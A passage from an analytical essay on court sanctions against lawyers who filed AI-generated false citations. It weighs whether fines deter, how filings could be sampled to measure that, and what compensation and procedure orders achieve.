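On November 13 she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She did not order more training, because he had already taken several courses on AI ethics. According to InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026), the firm escaped a penalty because it had limited unapproved tools, trained its staff and required review, but Rollo had not kept to its limits.

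One failure doesn't show that the training was useless, since nobody knows how many errors it helped other employees catch. But the policy, at least as these accounts describe it, allowed Rollo to both use the AI and review its output, because it required review by an experienced lawyer and he was one. The firm could close this gap by having someone other than the drafter record that they have opened every case the brief cites, and by refusing to file a brief without that record.

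Sparing the firm gives other firms a reason to write policies and train their staff. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* already recommends the questions in Will's July order as a checklist for law firms. But a firm may get credit for a policy that doesn't stop a bad brief.

### Whether penalties deter

Vaquill counted 14 US decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database from 2024, 207 from 2025 and, by October, 361 from 2026. Some judges have concluded from the continuing cases that penalties are too light. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and fined two lawyers $15,000 each.

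The judges may be right, but the counts can't show it. The number of decisions in a year is roughly

F × c × d

where F is the number of filings prepared with AI, c is the share of those that contain a false authority nobody checked, and d is the share of those bad filings that lead to a decision. Penalties are supposed to reduce c. Between 2024 and 2025 the count rose about 15-fold. If F and d each grew fivefold, the count would have risen 25-fold without any change in lawyers' care, and a 15-fold rise would mean that c had fallen by about 40%. Nobody knows the real values of F and d, so c may have risen or fallen.

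Courts seem to be checking filings more closely, which raises the chance of detection. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reviewed one motion itself and found eight citations that were inaccurate, irrelevant or from the wrong jurisdiction. The opposing lawyers had flagged only one false quotation, so the case would have looked much less serious without the court's own review.

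Monetary sanctions have also become less common relative to the number of cases. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 524 US cases in 2025, of which 97 (19%) led to a monetary sanction. There were 668 cases in 2026 by late July, of which 58 (9%) led to one. These figures include people who represented themselves, and judges may not yet have decided on penalties in some of the newer cases. But cases rose while a smaller share of them led to fines, so we can infer little from the rise about what consistent fines would achieve.

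Repeat offenders are stronger evidence that penalties don't always work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania lawyer cited a made-up case after a judge had already sanctioned the lawyer for citing others. After a lawyer in a Colorado libel case miscited a case again, a judge wrote that earlier sanctions had "little, if any, remedial impact" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026)). In New York, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ended a case as a sanction because a lawyer kept filing false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

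Warnings and fines failed to change these lawyers' behavior. But a lawyer who starts checking citations after a fine doesn't appear in the database again, and one who becomes more careful after reading about the fine may never appear at all. To measure how well penalties work on the people who receive them, researchers would have to follow everyone courts have fined or warned and compare how many in each group reoffend.

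### A comparison that could answer the question

To find out whether a penalty deters other people, researchers should draw filings at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and look up every authority in them. They should do this before and after the penalty takes effect, both in that court and in a similar court that made no change. The second court shows how much of any difference comes from better AI models or wider use of AI.

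Researchers could study the effect of Florida's amendment by comparing filings from before and after June 15, 2026 with filings from a neighboring state. They should analyze separately the Florida courts that already had their own AI orders, because the amendment changed less there.

The samples would have to be large because false citations are rare. If 1% of filings contain one and the rule halves that, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they add a second court. Software could do the first round of citation lookups.

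Preprint servers and conferences would be easier to study, since audits such as Zhao and colleagues' already count invented references that nobody reported. If one server began suspending authors for them, researchers could compare its rate of invented references with the rates at other servers before and after the change. The server would need to investigate before it punished anyone, since a false reference alone doesn't prove that the author used AI.

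### What rules and penalties can do besides deter

The best argument for these rules, whether or not fines deter anyone, is that a sanction order can make clear whose job it was to check a document that several people approved. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations. The judge also required Webb to send the order to every lawyer and paralegal at the firm.

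Courts can also order lawyers who file false citations to pay the people who find them. Failla ordered the New York lawyer to give nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In an Oregon case, two lawyers had to pay $110,204, including about $94,700 for legal fees. A fine that goes to the court doesn't compensate the opponent who spent hours looking for cases that don't exist. Opponents who expect to recover the cost have more reason to look up citations, and they may find the false ones before a judge relies on them.

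The threat of a penalty, like a ban, can encourage concealment. One lawyer told the Ninth Circuit three times that nobody had used AI on a brief, then said it was possible. The court suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months, mainly for their lack of candor. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they corrected the brief. Treating an early admission more leniently gives lawyers a reason to correct an error before it affects a ruling.

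A judge can also order a firm to add the check it lacked. In Maine, Judge Stacey Neumann told a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent such errors (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). A Kansas judge ordered a lawyer to file a certificate describing his firm's internal procedures (Law360, *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, 2026). In the Pennsylvania case with eight bad citations, one lawyer had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson" (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

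Orders like these are probably more useful than another small fine, but a written procedure can fail, as the one at Rollo's firm did. A judge could ask a firm to test its procedure by putting a few invented cases into a practice brief and reporting how many its reviewers caught.
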